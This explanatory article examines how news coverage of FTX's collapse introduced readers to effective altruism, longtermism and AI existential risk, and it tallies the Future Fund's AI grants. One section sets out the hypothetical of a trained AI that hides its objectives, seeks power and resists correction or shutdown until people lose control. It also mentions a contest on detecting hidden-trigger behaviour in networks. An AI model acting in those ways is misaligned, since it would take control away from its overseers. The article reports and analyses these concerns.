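# FTX coverage as the general public's first exposure to AI existential risk

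## What happened at FTX, and how was it connected with AI safety?

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. Sam Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019 and ran it until it collapsed in November 2022. He was also a major donor to AI safety, a small research field that tries to prevent future AI systems from causing a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. After the collapse, journalists had to explain to general readers who he was and where his money had gone, so articles about the scandal included short accounts of why anyone would fear that AI could end humanity. Those may have been the first such accounts some readers saw.

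### The collapse

At its height, FTX was the second-largest crypto exchange in the world. It advertised during the Super Bowl and was endorsed by the quarterback Tom Brady and the comedian Larry David (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Bankman-Fried had also founded a trading firm, Alameda Research. He falsely told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's own assets, and that Alameda got no special treatment. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, he had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts, and he channeled billions of dollars of deposits to it. The money repaid Alameda's lenders and funded investments, real estate and political donations.

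The trouble became public on 2 November 2022, when Ian Allison of the trade publication CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet. It listed $14.6 billion in assets and about $8 billion in liabilities, according to *Binance to sell FTX token holdings* (2022), from the crypto news site The Block. About $5.8 billion of those assets were in FTT, a token that FTX had created and that had value only as long as traders trusted FTX. Without FTT, Alameda had less than $9 billion to set against its debts, so any loss of confidence in the exchange would hit the trading firm at the same time.

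On 6 November Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its holdings of FTT. Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, replied that the leaked sheet left out more than $10 billion of assets. Customers still rushed to withdraw their money. On 8 November FTX stopped withdrawals, FTT lost 72 percent of its value, and Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy the exchange, according to a timeline from the accounting firm KPMG (2022). Binance dropped the plan the next day.

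The staff of the Future Fund resigned on 10 November. Bankman-Fried had launched the fund that February to make grants with his money. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honor many it had already promised. By 11 November FTX had filed for bankruptcy, the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022). FTX had gone from a $32 billion business to bankruptcy in nine days, according to CoinDesk (2023).

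Police in the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried lived, arrested him in December 2022, and the country sent him to the United States that month (Fortune, 2024). A New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison; his lawyers had asked for five to seven (Axios, *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*, 2024). Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

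### Effective altruism and earning to give

Bankman-Fried said that he had gone into finance to give the money away. He took the idea from effective altruism (EA), a movement that Oxford philosophers and others founded around 2010 to find the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and reasoning. Its starting point was an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Singer argued that anyone would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it muddied their clothes, and that refusing a small donation that would save a distant child is morally no different from letting the child in the pond drown. Two Oxford philosophers whom Singer had influenced, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, set up an organization in 2009 to collect pledges to donate a tenth of one's income, and the movement grew out of that and similar projects.

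MacAskill met Bankman-Fried while Bankman-Fried was still a student, and advised him to think about "earning to give". McBain (2023) explains the reasoning in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*. A gifted graduate who becomes a doctor in a poor country might save 500 lives a year, but as a banker the graduate could pay the salaries of ten such doctors. If the graduate turned down the medical post, someone else would probably fill it, but no one else would make the banker's donations. Bankman-Fried took a job in finance and later moved into crypto.

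In its early years the movement was best known for cheap measures against disease in poor countries, such as bed nets that protect children from malaria. Over time many of its leaders adopted longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill made the case for it to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*, published in 2022, months before FTX collapsed. McBain cites an estimate from the *Economist* that longtermist causes were by then receiving 40 percent of the movement's funding.

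The Future Fund belonged to this branch of the movement. MacAskill advised it, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead ran it. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022. The summary in *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, 2022) lists the safe development of AI first among the fund's areas of interest, ahead of biological catastrophes, better institutions, economic growth and relations between great powers. Bankman-Fried had separately led a large investment in Anthropic, a company that builds advanced AI and studies how to control it.

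### From future people to AI research

FTX's connection with AI safety came through longtermism, not through its crypto business. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. AI safety, as journalists used the phrase in 2022, meant mainly research to keep very capable future AI from causing catastrophe. Kahn (2022) warned in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that the phrase misleads newcomers, who would expect it to cover software that discriminates by race or sex. Researchers put that problem, and other harms from AI already in use, under AI ethics, and relations between the two camps were bitter.

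The reasoning that took longtermist donors to AI safety has four premises:

1. People who will live in the future count morally, just as people alive now do.
2. There could be very many of them.
3. Human extinction would forfeit all of their lives.
4. Advanced AI might cause human extinction.

Hardly anyone rejects a mild form of the moral claim that future people matter. For example, it is wrong to bury poison where it will leak into a river in 200 years, even though none of the victims has been born yet. Longtermists go further and hold that when people are born makes no difference to how much they matter.

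Nobody can do more than guess at the number of future people. McBain reports that MacAskill suggested 10<sup>24</sup> as a reasonable estimate in a 2021 paper, which is over a hundred trillion people for every one alive today. If humanity settles the galaxy and creates conscious digital minds, the figure might be 10<sup>45</sup>. Numbers this large outweigh everything else in the calculation. On MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics could add 200 million future lives, while the same $100 given to a malaria charity saves 0.025 of a life. The computer scientist Vaden Masrani replied that these were "made-up numbers", and that adjusting them could justify cutting off any charity. His objection has some merit, because an argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous population depends heavily on two quantities that no one has measured. It also assumes that multiplying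 them is the right way to choose under uncertainty, which is disputed.

The premise about extinction is partly factual and partly moral. An extinct species does not recover, but whether it is a loss if future people never exist is a moral question. One can believe that we must not harm the people who will exist and still deny that anyone loses out by never coming to exist. On that view, extinction would be terrible for those who died in it, but the absence of 10<sup>24</sup> descendants would not make it worse. Longtermists who rely on the big numbers have to reject that view, which philosophers have debated for decades without settling.

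Whether advanced AI might cause extinction is also a factual question, which moral theory can't settle. A longtermist who thinks the danger is remote will fund something else. Kahn also lists pandemics, bioweapons, nuclear war and asteroids among the movement's concerns. Effective altruists ranked climate change lower because they thought it was unlikely to kill everyone, and a disaster that leaves survivors doesn't destroy humanity's whole future. To fund AI safety research, a donor must also believe that research done today can reduce the danger, an assumption that often goes unstated.

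### The argument for danger from AI

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what objectives it has acquired. Those objectives may differ from the intended ones in ways that stay hidden until the system meets a situation unlike its training. If the system could also make and carry out long plans better than people can, it would have a reason to seek power and resist correction, even though nobody gave it either goal. More money, computing power and influence would usually help it achieve its objective, whatever that was, and it would fail if someone switched it off or retrained it to pursue a different one. The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. People can notice and repair the fault as long as they are more capable than the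 system. Against a superintelligence they might lose that ability permanently, and humanity could then die out because the system had other uses for the land, energy and materials that people need to live. Skeptics doubt that training produces systems with such single-minded aims, or expect smaller failures to come first and give developers time to learn.

Many people accept this argument without being longtermists, because it does not depend on concern for future generations. If the danger could arrive within the lifetimes of the eight billion people now alive, concern for them is reason enough to worry. Kahn observed that several technology investors, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of the founders of the AI company OpenAI, shared many of the movement's beliefs about AI without necessarily belonging to it. Kahn himself doubted that civilization-threatening AI was close, but he did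 not want to find out that he was wrong in a world where nobody had worked on preventing a catastrophe.

Longtermism changes how small a risk is worth spending money to reduce. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 8,000 of the people alive today, which is a good result, but other charities could compete with it. If 10<sup>24</sup> future people are counted as well, the same cut saves 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average, and no other charity could compete. People who put the danger from AI at one in ten don't need to count future people to justify spending money on reducing it, but people who put it at one in a million probably do, at least to justify spending as much as Bankman-Fried promised.

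### Three meanings of "first exposure"

Did coverage of FTX give the general public its first exposure to existential risk from AI? Did the association with a fraud then change how people responded to the arguments and the organizations behind them? The answers depend on what was new to readers in November 2022.

The FTX coverage may have introduced some readers to the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Others may have already known the idea, perhaps from a film, but learned that an organized movement of philosophers, researchers and donors took it seriously enough to build careers on it. Readers who had heard of the movement may have learned only that it had a great deal of money, much of it from Bankman-Fried.

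FTX coverage could have introduced people to the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, to the AI safety movement, or to the movement's finances, and each possibility calls for different evidence. If many people were already telling pollsters before 2022 that AI might cause human extinction, the coverage can't have introduced them to that idea, though it may well have introduced them to the movement or its finances. The scandal's likely effect also depends on what readers already knew. Readers who first met the idea in a story about Bankman-Fried had little else to judge it by. Those who had known the idea for years and were learning only about the donations had more reason to think worse of the recipients than of the idea.

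## How did the explainers describe longtermism and the danger from AI?

Most journalists who explained Bankman-Fried's philosophy after FTX collapsed mentioned AI, but hardly any explained why it might be dangerous. They wrote at length about the moral side of longtermism, such as how much future people matter, and covered AI in a sentence or less. A newcomer could finish one of these articles knowing that some very rich people were afraid of rogue AI without learning the reasons for their fear.

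Nine articles from the weeks after the collapse give a sense of how the descriptions varied, but they were hand-picked and don't represent FTX coverage as a whole. All nine discuss effective altruism and eight mention AI, while a reporter writing about customers' losses had no reason to bring up either. Five are critical commentary rather than news, none comes from television or radio, and it is unclear how many people read them.

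### From no mention to a headline

In *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, an Associated Press story, Beaty and Gamboa (2022) did not mention AI. They described a movement that favors donations with the largest impact on the most people, and mentioned future generations in only one clause, on the belief that all lives count equally no matter when people live. Their main example of a grant was for journalism about pandemics. Associated Press stories run in newspapers and on websites around the world and can reach far more people than a magazine essay. This may therefore have been the most widely read of the nine articles, and it did not introduce readers to the idea that AI might destroy humanity.

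Fortune's AI editor covered the subject twice in less than a day. On the evening of 14 November, Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* on the charities that had lost their funding. He mentioned AI once, well into the story, as the last item in a list of "speculative future catastrophes" that also included nuclear war, asteroids and pathogens that do not exist yet. Kahn wrote that a powerful AI might try to eliminate humans "either by accident or purposefully", but did not elaborate.

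The following afternoon, Kahn put AI in the headline of a newsletter, Eye on AI. He defined AI safety, which he also called "the alignment problem", and distinguished it from AI ethics. He described one use of the money, prizes for systems that spot dangerous behavior emerging in neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI. He wrote that the field could lose talented students as well as money, because disillusionment with effective altruism might put them off. He came closest to giving a reason for worry when he wrote that both camps were trying to get AI systems to do what people want and nothing else.

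The two articles probably differ because they were written for different audiences. The news story was for people interested in business and charity, while the newsletter's subscribers had signed up to read about AI. The newsletter gave the fullest explanation of the nine, but its readers were the most likely to have seen the idea before.

Other explainers typically gave AI a single clause. Nicholas Kulish of The New York Times mentioned it alongside sending people to distant planets. The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism*, a digest of other outlets' work, took its definition of longtermism from Vice and its only words on AI from The Economist. The Economist had described longtermist causes as ranging from "boosting economic growth" to reducing the risk from "rogue artificial intelligence". The business site Quartz gave rogue AI as an example of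 the "speculative worries" that longtermists can rank above cholera or deforestation. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* had one mocking sentence, about effective altruists who "fretted a lot" over "Matrix-like potential dangers", a reference to the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity.

Edward Ongweso Jr wrote at much greater length for Vice, but almost all of it was moral philosophy. He covered Singer's essay, the history of utilitarianism, and the "repugnant conclusion", which the philosopher Derek Parfit identified as an implication of some theories of population. It holds that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. Ongweso took MacAskill's acceptance of this as a sign that longtermists would let people today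 live horribly for the sake of a bigger future population. That doesn't follow, because Parfit was comparing imaginary populations, not recommending that anyone impoverish a real one. The fear of AI doesn't depend on the repugnant conclusion either, since someone who rejects it can still think it would be terrible if everybody died.

Ongweso mentioned AI three times in his Vice essay and dismissed the danger without explaining why people believed in it. He gave AI as an example of an existential risk, called a well-known book on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom "alarmist", and closed by arguing that moral frameworks like longtermism are the real threat to humanity, "Not rogue superintelligent AIs".

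A second article in The New Republic, about climate change, was just as lopsided in a different way. The writer objected that 80,000 Hours, a careers site run by effective altruists, ranked climate change only seventh among the world's problems, and gave the site's reasoning in numbers. The site put the risk of extinction from climate change alone at roughly one in a million, and guessed that its contribution to other dangers, such as nuclear war, was about one in 10,000. The article gave AI, which topped the same list, one sentence about a machine carrying out a plan "to kill or enslave all of humanity", with no figure or reasoning.

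Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) was more sympathetic to the movement, but the writer doubted that ordinary donors would ever pay to prevent an AI takeover that might happen "500 years from now".

Every one of the nine writers quoted MacAskill, so the table names only the critics.

| Article | Where AI first comes up | How the writer described it | Reason given for danger | Critics cited | Listed beside or compared with |
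|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaty and Gamboa, Associated Press | Never | – | – | Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz | – |
| Kahn, news story | Late, in a list | Might try to eliminate humans | None | Moskovitz; a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism | New pathogens, nuclear war, asteroids |
| Kahn, newsletter | Headline | Superpowerful future AI that could destroy humanity | Partial: it may not do what people want | AI ethics researchers, unnamed | Pandemics, bioweapons, nuclear war, asteroids |
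| Vice | Passage on longtermism's Oxford roots | Superintelligent; "rogue" | None | Philosopher Emile Torres; economist Tyler Cowen | Nothing specific |
| The Week | Definition of longtermism | "Rogue" | None | Newspaper and magazine columnists | Economic growth |
| Quartz | Definition of longtermism | "Rogue"; speculative | None | Researcher Carla Zoe Cremer | Cholera, deforestation |
| The New Republic, on moral emptiness | Third paragraph | "Matrix-like" | None | Cremer | Global health, factory farming, nuclear war |
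| The New Republic, on climate | Fourth paragraph | A plan to kill or enslave everyone | None | A reviewer of MacAskill's book | Climate change |
| Inside Philanthropy | Breakdown of the movement's spending | "Unrestrained"; a takeover centuries away | None | None | Engineered pathogens, nuclear war |

None of the nine writers quoted anyone on why an advanced AI would or wouldn't be dangerous. MacAskill is a moral philosopher, and the people quoted against him mostly talked about philanthropy, ethics or FTX. The New Republic credited MacAskill with a statement that, according to Kahn, came from Max Dalton, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

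Gebru (2022), an AI ethics researcher and fierce critic of effective altruism, also thought the press was neglecting AI. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published on 13 December, she wrote that the crypto scandal had brought scrutiny to the movement, but that journalists had written less about its influence on AI research. She wanted more coverage because she thought the movement was driving a race to spread dangerous systems in the name of safety.

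### What the Future Fund said it was worried about

The Future Fund had published its reasons for worrying about AI. In September 2022, seven weeks before its staff resigned, it announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for anyone who could change its mind. Beckstead's announcement included the fund's main concern: "Advanced AI systems might acquire undesirable objectives and pursue power in unintended ways". The fund worried that people could then lose most or all of their influence over the future. Many writers left this concern out, though the quoted part is only thirteen words long. The Guardian did quote the fund's reason for worry, in an article that opened with killer robots and discussed AI alongside space colonies and cyborgs.

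The fund also feared that a small group of people with a lead in AI might gain enormous power and misuse it, even if the AI did exactly what they told it to do. None of the nine writers mentioned this danger, which many readers might have found easier to believe because it does not require a machine to rebel.

Beckstead also put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 20 percent by 2043 and 60 percent by 2100. AGI here meant AI that would change the economy about as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. If AGI arrived by 2070, Beckstead saw a 15 percent chance that people would lose control of it and that humanity would die out or lose much of its potential. These were personal estimates that the rest of the team did not necessarily share.

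Beckstead's figures imply a roughly 6 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and end in catastrophe. He thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in any given year at the time as in a year at the end of the century. If the yearly chance falls steadily and adds up to 60 percent by 2100, the chance of AGI by 2070 is about 41 percent. Multiplying that by the 15 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives gives about 6 percent.

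Inside Philanthropy badly misstated what longtermist donors believed when it gave the figure of "500 years". Beckstead thought AGI would more likely than not arrive within 80 years, and he did not rule out its arrival within five or ten. A reader who believed the longer figure would have concluded that the fund was spending money on a problem that would only affect people centuries from now.

Kahn and Quartz both used the word "speculative", which was fair. Beckstead said the probabilities were the odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against, not the results of detailed models with strong evidence behind them. They drew on judgments about how fast computer hardware would improve and how much computing power a human-level AI would need, and Beckstead admitted to being extremely uncertain about the latter.

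The same post said it was a real possibility that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". The fund was offering the prizes for that reason, and it had arranged for outside forecasters to check its judging. None of the nine articles mentions this, although several portray longtermists as arrogant about their ability to calculate. A critic could fairly answer that the fund had committed tens of millions of dollars before it asked for a second opinion. But readers would have had a different impression of the fund's confidence if the articles had included these details.

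### Billionaires and science fiction

Writers who gave no reason for the fear usually said who held it. Vice described longtermism as an ideology for the tech elite. The New Republic called the movement something close to "two rich people's vanity project", referring to Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz, and argued that it chose causes that would not offend billionaires. As evidence, the writer searched the movement's online forum and found five posts on economic inequality, compared with 39 on blockchain technology and 205 on the welfare of wild animals.

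The count does suggest that effective altruists weren't much interested in inequality, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The focus on donors also left out AI researchers, whose views a newcomer would have wanted to know. Kahn reported in the newsletter that a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, three of the leading AI laboratories, either belonged to the movement or shared its belief that AI could lead to human extinction. It would be reasonable to suspect a fad if only crypto investors feared AI, but when some of the people building it are also afraid, that is at least a reason to ask them why. They might be wrong too, or might enjoy thinking of their work as momentous.

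Much of the remaining description came from science fiction. Besides the reference to *The Matrix*, The New Republic's climate article included jokes about warding off "space crimes in the year 3423" and about "intergalactic genocide". This made AI risk familiar to anyone who had seen the films, but it misrepresented how the danger would arise, because film robots tend to resent people and the danger Beckstead described requires no ill will.

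Writers who mentioned AI alongside distant planets or space colonies were pairing one of the fund's largest areas with one of its smallest. In a June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 76 grants and investments in AI, worth about $20 million, and seven in "space governance", worth less than $1 million in total.

Inside Philanthropy mislabeled the FTX Future Fund's AI work as "AI ethics", which would have suggested to most readers that the fund was fighting discrimination by software. The fund's own examples were research on AI safety and alignment, including $50,000 in prize money for a contest to detect whether a neural network will suddenly change its behavior when some hidden condition is met. Its statement on AI did mention algorithmic bias as a present problem, but AI ethics and AI safety were rival fields, as Kahn had explained six days earlier.

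### AI or malaria nets

Several writers described effective altruism as having declined from malaria nets to imaginary robots. Quartz praised the movement's spending on nets and deworming medicine because "money effected real change", and contrasted it with a drift toward speculative attempts to protect the future.

The movement's priorities had shifted, and a donor who gives a dollar to AI research can't also spend it on bed nets, but the comparison gave a misleading idea of the sums. Inside Philanthropy reported that GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve, had directed $529 million to its choices in 2021, more than double the year before. Most of those charities worked on global health. A breakdown by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put global health at 44 percent of the movement's giving and AI at 10 percent.

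Todd's figures predate most of FTX's giving. The *Economist* estimate that McBain cited, of 40 percent for longtermist causes of every kind, suggests that the balance was changing fast. Even so, funding for both nets and AI was growing. Inside Philanthropy's writer complained that much of the coverage had blurred or missed the distinction between longtermism and the older, "short-term" kind of effective altruism, which had done well before Bankman-Fried and would probably continue without him.

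The contrast with bed nets also affected how AI risk came across. Readers already know that malaria kills children, so a writer can mention it without explaining it. The danger from AI needs an argument, and without one it is bound to look frivolous beside malaria, whatever its merits.

### Longtermism as the whole explanation

Almost all the writers who mentioned AI presented the fear of it as a consequence of longtermism. According to Quartz, effective altruists count everyone who might benefit from a good deed, including people not yet born, and by that count a risk such as rogue AI can rank above cholera. Kahn's newsletter likewise started with the number of future people, then moved to preventing extinction, and from there to work on AI.

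This is accurate about the Future Fund's motives, since its stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects. But concern for future people doesn't explain why someone would worry more about AI than about asteroids. That priority depends on how likely each disaster is and how far money could reduce the risk.

The ranking that annoyed The New Republic depends heavily on the odds. The article gave 80,000 Hours' figure of about one in 10,000 for climate change's contribution to other existential risks. Beckstead's odds imply about 6 percent for AI by 2070, some 600 times higher. The comparison is loose, because the numbers come from different people and Beckstead's includes futures in which humanity survives but loses control. Still, a gap that size would put AI far ahead of climate change on any list of threats to humanity's survival, even without a special theory about the unborn.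 Because the article left out the 6 percent estimate, readers could not ask whether it was sensible, and the ranking looked like plain indifference to climate change.

The omission also made it easy for readers who found longtermism absurd to dismiss the fear of AI as just a consequence of it. But a 6 percent risk would matter even to people who care only about those now alive. The public could have rejected everything Vice reported about trillions of future lives and would still have had to decide whether the technical claim was true.

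### What journalists were already writing before the collapse

All of these ways of describing AI risk predate the scandal. MIT Technology Review published *Inside effective altruism*, a long feature by Rebecca Ackermann, on 17 October 2022, less than four weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Ackermann described Bankman-Fried as "one of the richest crypto executives in the world".

Ackermann was already describing the causes he funded as "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". She listed the tech billionaires funding work on them and noted that for a growing number of effective altruists, these causes now took priority over mosquito nets and vitamin A. She defined longtermism as the belief that unlikely threats, "like a humanity-destroying AI revolt" or biological warfare, are the most pressing problems. Her definition makes fear of AI part of longtermism, although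 someone could be a longtermist and think AI is harmless.

The theme of a movement that had lost its way appeared even earlier, in *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022), a New Yorker profile of MacAskill published in August. In the subtitle, the magazine said that MacAskill's movement had set out to help the global poor, noted that his followers now "fret about runaway A.I.", and asked whether they had lost their way. The New Republic's writer cited the profile in November and also used the verb "fret".

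Such borrowing was common. As Beaty and Gamboa noted, MacAskill's book had set off a wave of articles that summer. Reporters who had to explain effective altruism quickly could therefore draw on many recent descriptions. The Week took its definition from Vice and its mention of AI from The Economist, so the three do not count as three independent judgments that AI deserved only a clause.

In some respects Ackermann's readers had learned more about AI than most people who came to the subject through the scandal. MIT Technology Review quoted MacAskill's warning about AI systems that "seek to gain power rather than promote a thriving society", and about authoritarians who might use AI to make their ideology permanent. These are close to the Future Fund's two fears. Ackermann also mentioned the prizes for critical perspectives on AI and interviewed Gebru, who worked in the field and found it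 "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good meant working on artificial general intelligence.

Many journalists had been skeptical of AI risk, or amused by it, while Bankman-Fried was still admired, so a skeptical tone in November is poor evidence that the fraud had turned them against it. Carmichael (2023) judged in *Questioning the analytical methods of Effective Altruism* that the bankruptcy and criminal charges "re-focused and intensified existing criticisms" of the movement, and the articles fit that description.

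After the collapse, critics could argue, as Ackermann could not have in October, that people who hadn't foreseen the failure of their own main donor were poorly qualified to forecast the end of the world. Inside Philanthropy predicted that donors would think so, and Vice quoted a version of the argument from Cowen. Both articles presented it as a criticism of longtermists' foresight in general. Neither writer applied it to a particular claim about AI or had given readers such a claim.

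## What did the press report about FTX's money for AI safety?

Several articles reported how much money Bankman-Fried had put into longtermist causes without giving any reason to fear AI, and their figures differed widely. The largest figure, more than $530 million for AI alone, appeared in Cade Metz's December 2022 New York Times article *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* About $500 million of that had bought shares in Anthropic, which left roughly $30 million for the charities, professors and students most readers would have pictured as the recipients.

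### How the Future Fund gave money away

The Future Fund wanted to learn how to give away large sums quickly. On 28 February 2022 it invited anyone to apply for funding within three weeks. It received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, for about $26 million, according to the June update from the FTX Future Fund. The staff also picked 25 projects themselves, and these grants were much larger on average and totaled $73 million.

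Most AI grants came from "regrantors", more than 100 people whom the fund had given budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. A regrantor proposed a grant, the staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and the fund usually answered within 72 hours. The fund hoped that regrantors would know of good projects its staff had never heard of. By mid-June they had made 168 grants and investments worth $31 million, although more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any. Of the fund's 76 AI grants and investments, 60 came from regrantors, 15 from the open call and one from the staff.

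The staff's single AI grant was for about $5 million. A regrantor gave another $5 million to Ought, a group building a research assistant on top of a language model, partly to learn how people could supervise AI by checking the steps of its work. These two grants probably made up about half of the $20 million that the fund had put into AI by June. The smaller grants went to more than 20 university students, who received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly on AI safety, and to a researcher who got $42,600 for salary and computing.

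Much of the rest went to universities and training. The mathematician Lionel Levine received $1.5 million to work with students and colleagues at Cornell on alignment theory, the study of how to make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students. The research group AI Impacts was to get up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform people.

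Two nonprofits became better known than most other recipients. The Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), a summary of Metz's reporting published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, received at least $6.5 million in 2022. That sum became public only a year later, when FTX's bankruptcy lawyers asked about it.

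Kahn chose prizes at machine learning conferences as the example of what the fund supported. They made a good example because a newcomer could understand them. But the $50,000 contest on hidden changes in a network's behavior and $30,000 in prizes at a computer vision conference for papers on making AI systems harder to fool together came to less than half a percent of the AI money.

### The $1.5 million prize

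The fund offered a much bigger prize for changing its mind about AI, whether the entrant argued that its spending on AI was a waste or that it was not nearly worried enough. Anyone whose published analysis moved Beckstead's 15 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AGI down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent would win $500,000. Moving it below 3 percent or above 75 percent would win $1.5 million. The fund made a similar offer for its estimate of a 20 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2043.

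The fund also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, even if it changed nobody's mind. It guaranteed only six prizes, three of $50,000 and three of $15,000, totaling $195,000. It would pay the maximum of $1.5 million only if somebody transformed its view of the subject.

The contest drew some attention before FTX collapsed. Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022) described it to academic philosophers in September, noting the size of the prizes and the odd condition for winning them. The fund's staff resigned six weeks before the 23 December deadline for entries, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, later ran a contest on two of the same questions, with $225,000 in prizes for six winners.

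### From $132 million to $530 million

By the end of June the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments across all its areas, worth about $132 million. Service (2022) cited this figure in *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists*, published in *Science*, and warned that it was unclear how much of the money had reached recipients. The article's subheading listed "AI ethics" among the causes, the same mislabeling that appeared in Inside Philanthropy.

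Kahn gave a later figure of $160 million and called it "pledged". Fortune (2022) reported that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million, while Inside Philanthropy credited that sum to the Future Fund alone.

These totals are probably one running count taken at different dates. The fund published its regrants on a separate page from its other grants. If Kahn's $160 million came from the main page, adding the $31 million of regrants reported in June gives $191 million. This is a guess, but it would explain why two outlets attributed the same figure to different organizations. It would also mean that Fortune's readers could easily have counted some money twice, because the article said the Future Fund planned to give $100 million on top of the $190 million.

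None of these figures shows how much money was paid out. A funder can commit to a three-year grant and pay only the first installment before going bankrupt. In October the FTX Foundation had put its giving at $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. If the $90 million counted only payments, and the fund had committed $190 million, recipients had received less than half of what it had promised them. The resignation letter also suggested that some of the promised money had not been paid.

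| Total | Reported by | Verb | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $132 million | Service | Awarded | 262 Future Fund grants and investments, all causes, to June 2022 |
| $160 million | Kahn | Pledged | Future Fund, all causes |
| $190 million | Fortune | Donated | FTX Foundation and related nonprofits, all causes |
| Over $190 million | Inside Philanthropy | Donated | Future Fund, all causes |
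| Over $530 million | The New York Times | Spent | AI only, including $500 million of Anthropic shares |

Metz's total is the largest in the table even though it covers the fewest causes. The New York Times subheadline described the money as "spent" to battle the dangers of AI. The summary in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* more carefully said that FTX had "given or promised" it to more than 70 AI-related organizations. The same summary put Anthropic's part at $500 million and the Future Fund's money for AI safety at $30 million, so Anthropic accounted for about 94 percent of Metz's total.

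### A grant and a share purchase

Bankman-Fried made the Anthropic investment in late 2021, a few months before the Future Fund existed. He got 13.5 percent of the company for $500 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Unlike a grant, which obliges a charity only to do the promised work, an investment buys part of a company that the investor can later sell at a profit or a loss.

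There was a case for counting the Anthropic shares as money for AI safety. Bankman-Fried invested partly because he and Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei were both concerned about the risks of powerful AI, and Anthropic did study how to keep AI under control. But it also built powerful AI, which is expensive, and nobody outside the company could have known how much of the $500 million went to each. Critics of the AI safety movement would have objected that much of the money had paid for building the dangerous technology itself. Kahn avoided the problem by reporting the fund's grants separately from the $580 million investment round that Bankman-Fried had led.

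A reader who saw only the headline figure of $530 million would have greatly overestimated the size of AI safety as a charitable cause. Split among 70 organizations, that is an average of more than $7 million each. Without Anthropic, the average drops to about $430,000, and even that is high for a typical recipient. Regrantors made most of the fund's AI grants, and about two-thirds of regrants in all areas were for less than $50,000.

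The rest of the field was small as well. Benjamin Todd estimated that effective altruists gave about $420 million a year to all causes before most of FTX's giving. AI's share was 10 percent, or about $42 million. By the headline figure, one donor had provided more than 12 years of that funding within about a year. The $30 million in grants was less than one year's worth, but still a large loss for such a small field.

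AI's share of the money Bankman-Fried put into his causes also depends on whether the Anthropic investment is counted. In the Future Fund's June figures, AI accounted for 29 percent of grants and investments by number but only 15 percent of the money, or $20 million. Work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes got $30 million, and effective altruism itself got $34 million. Counting the $500 million invested in Anthropic would raise AI's share of the money to 82 percent.

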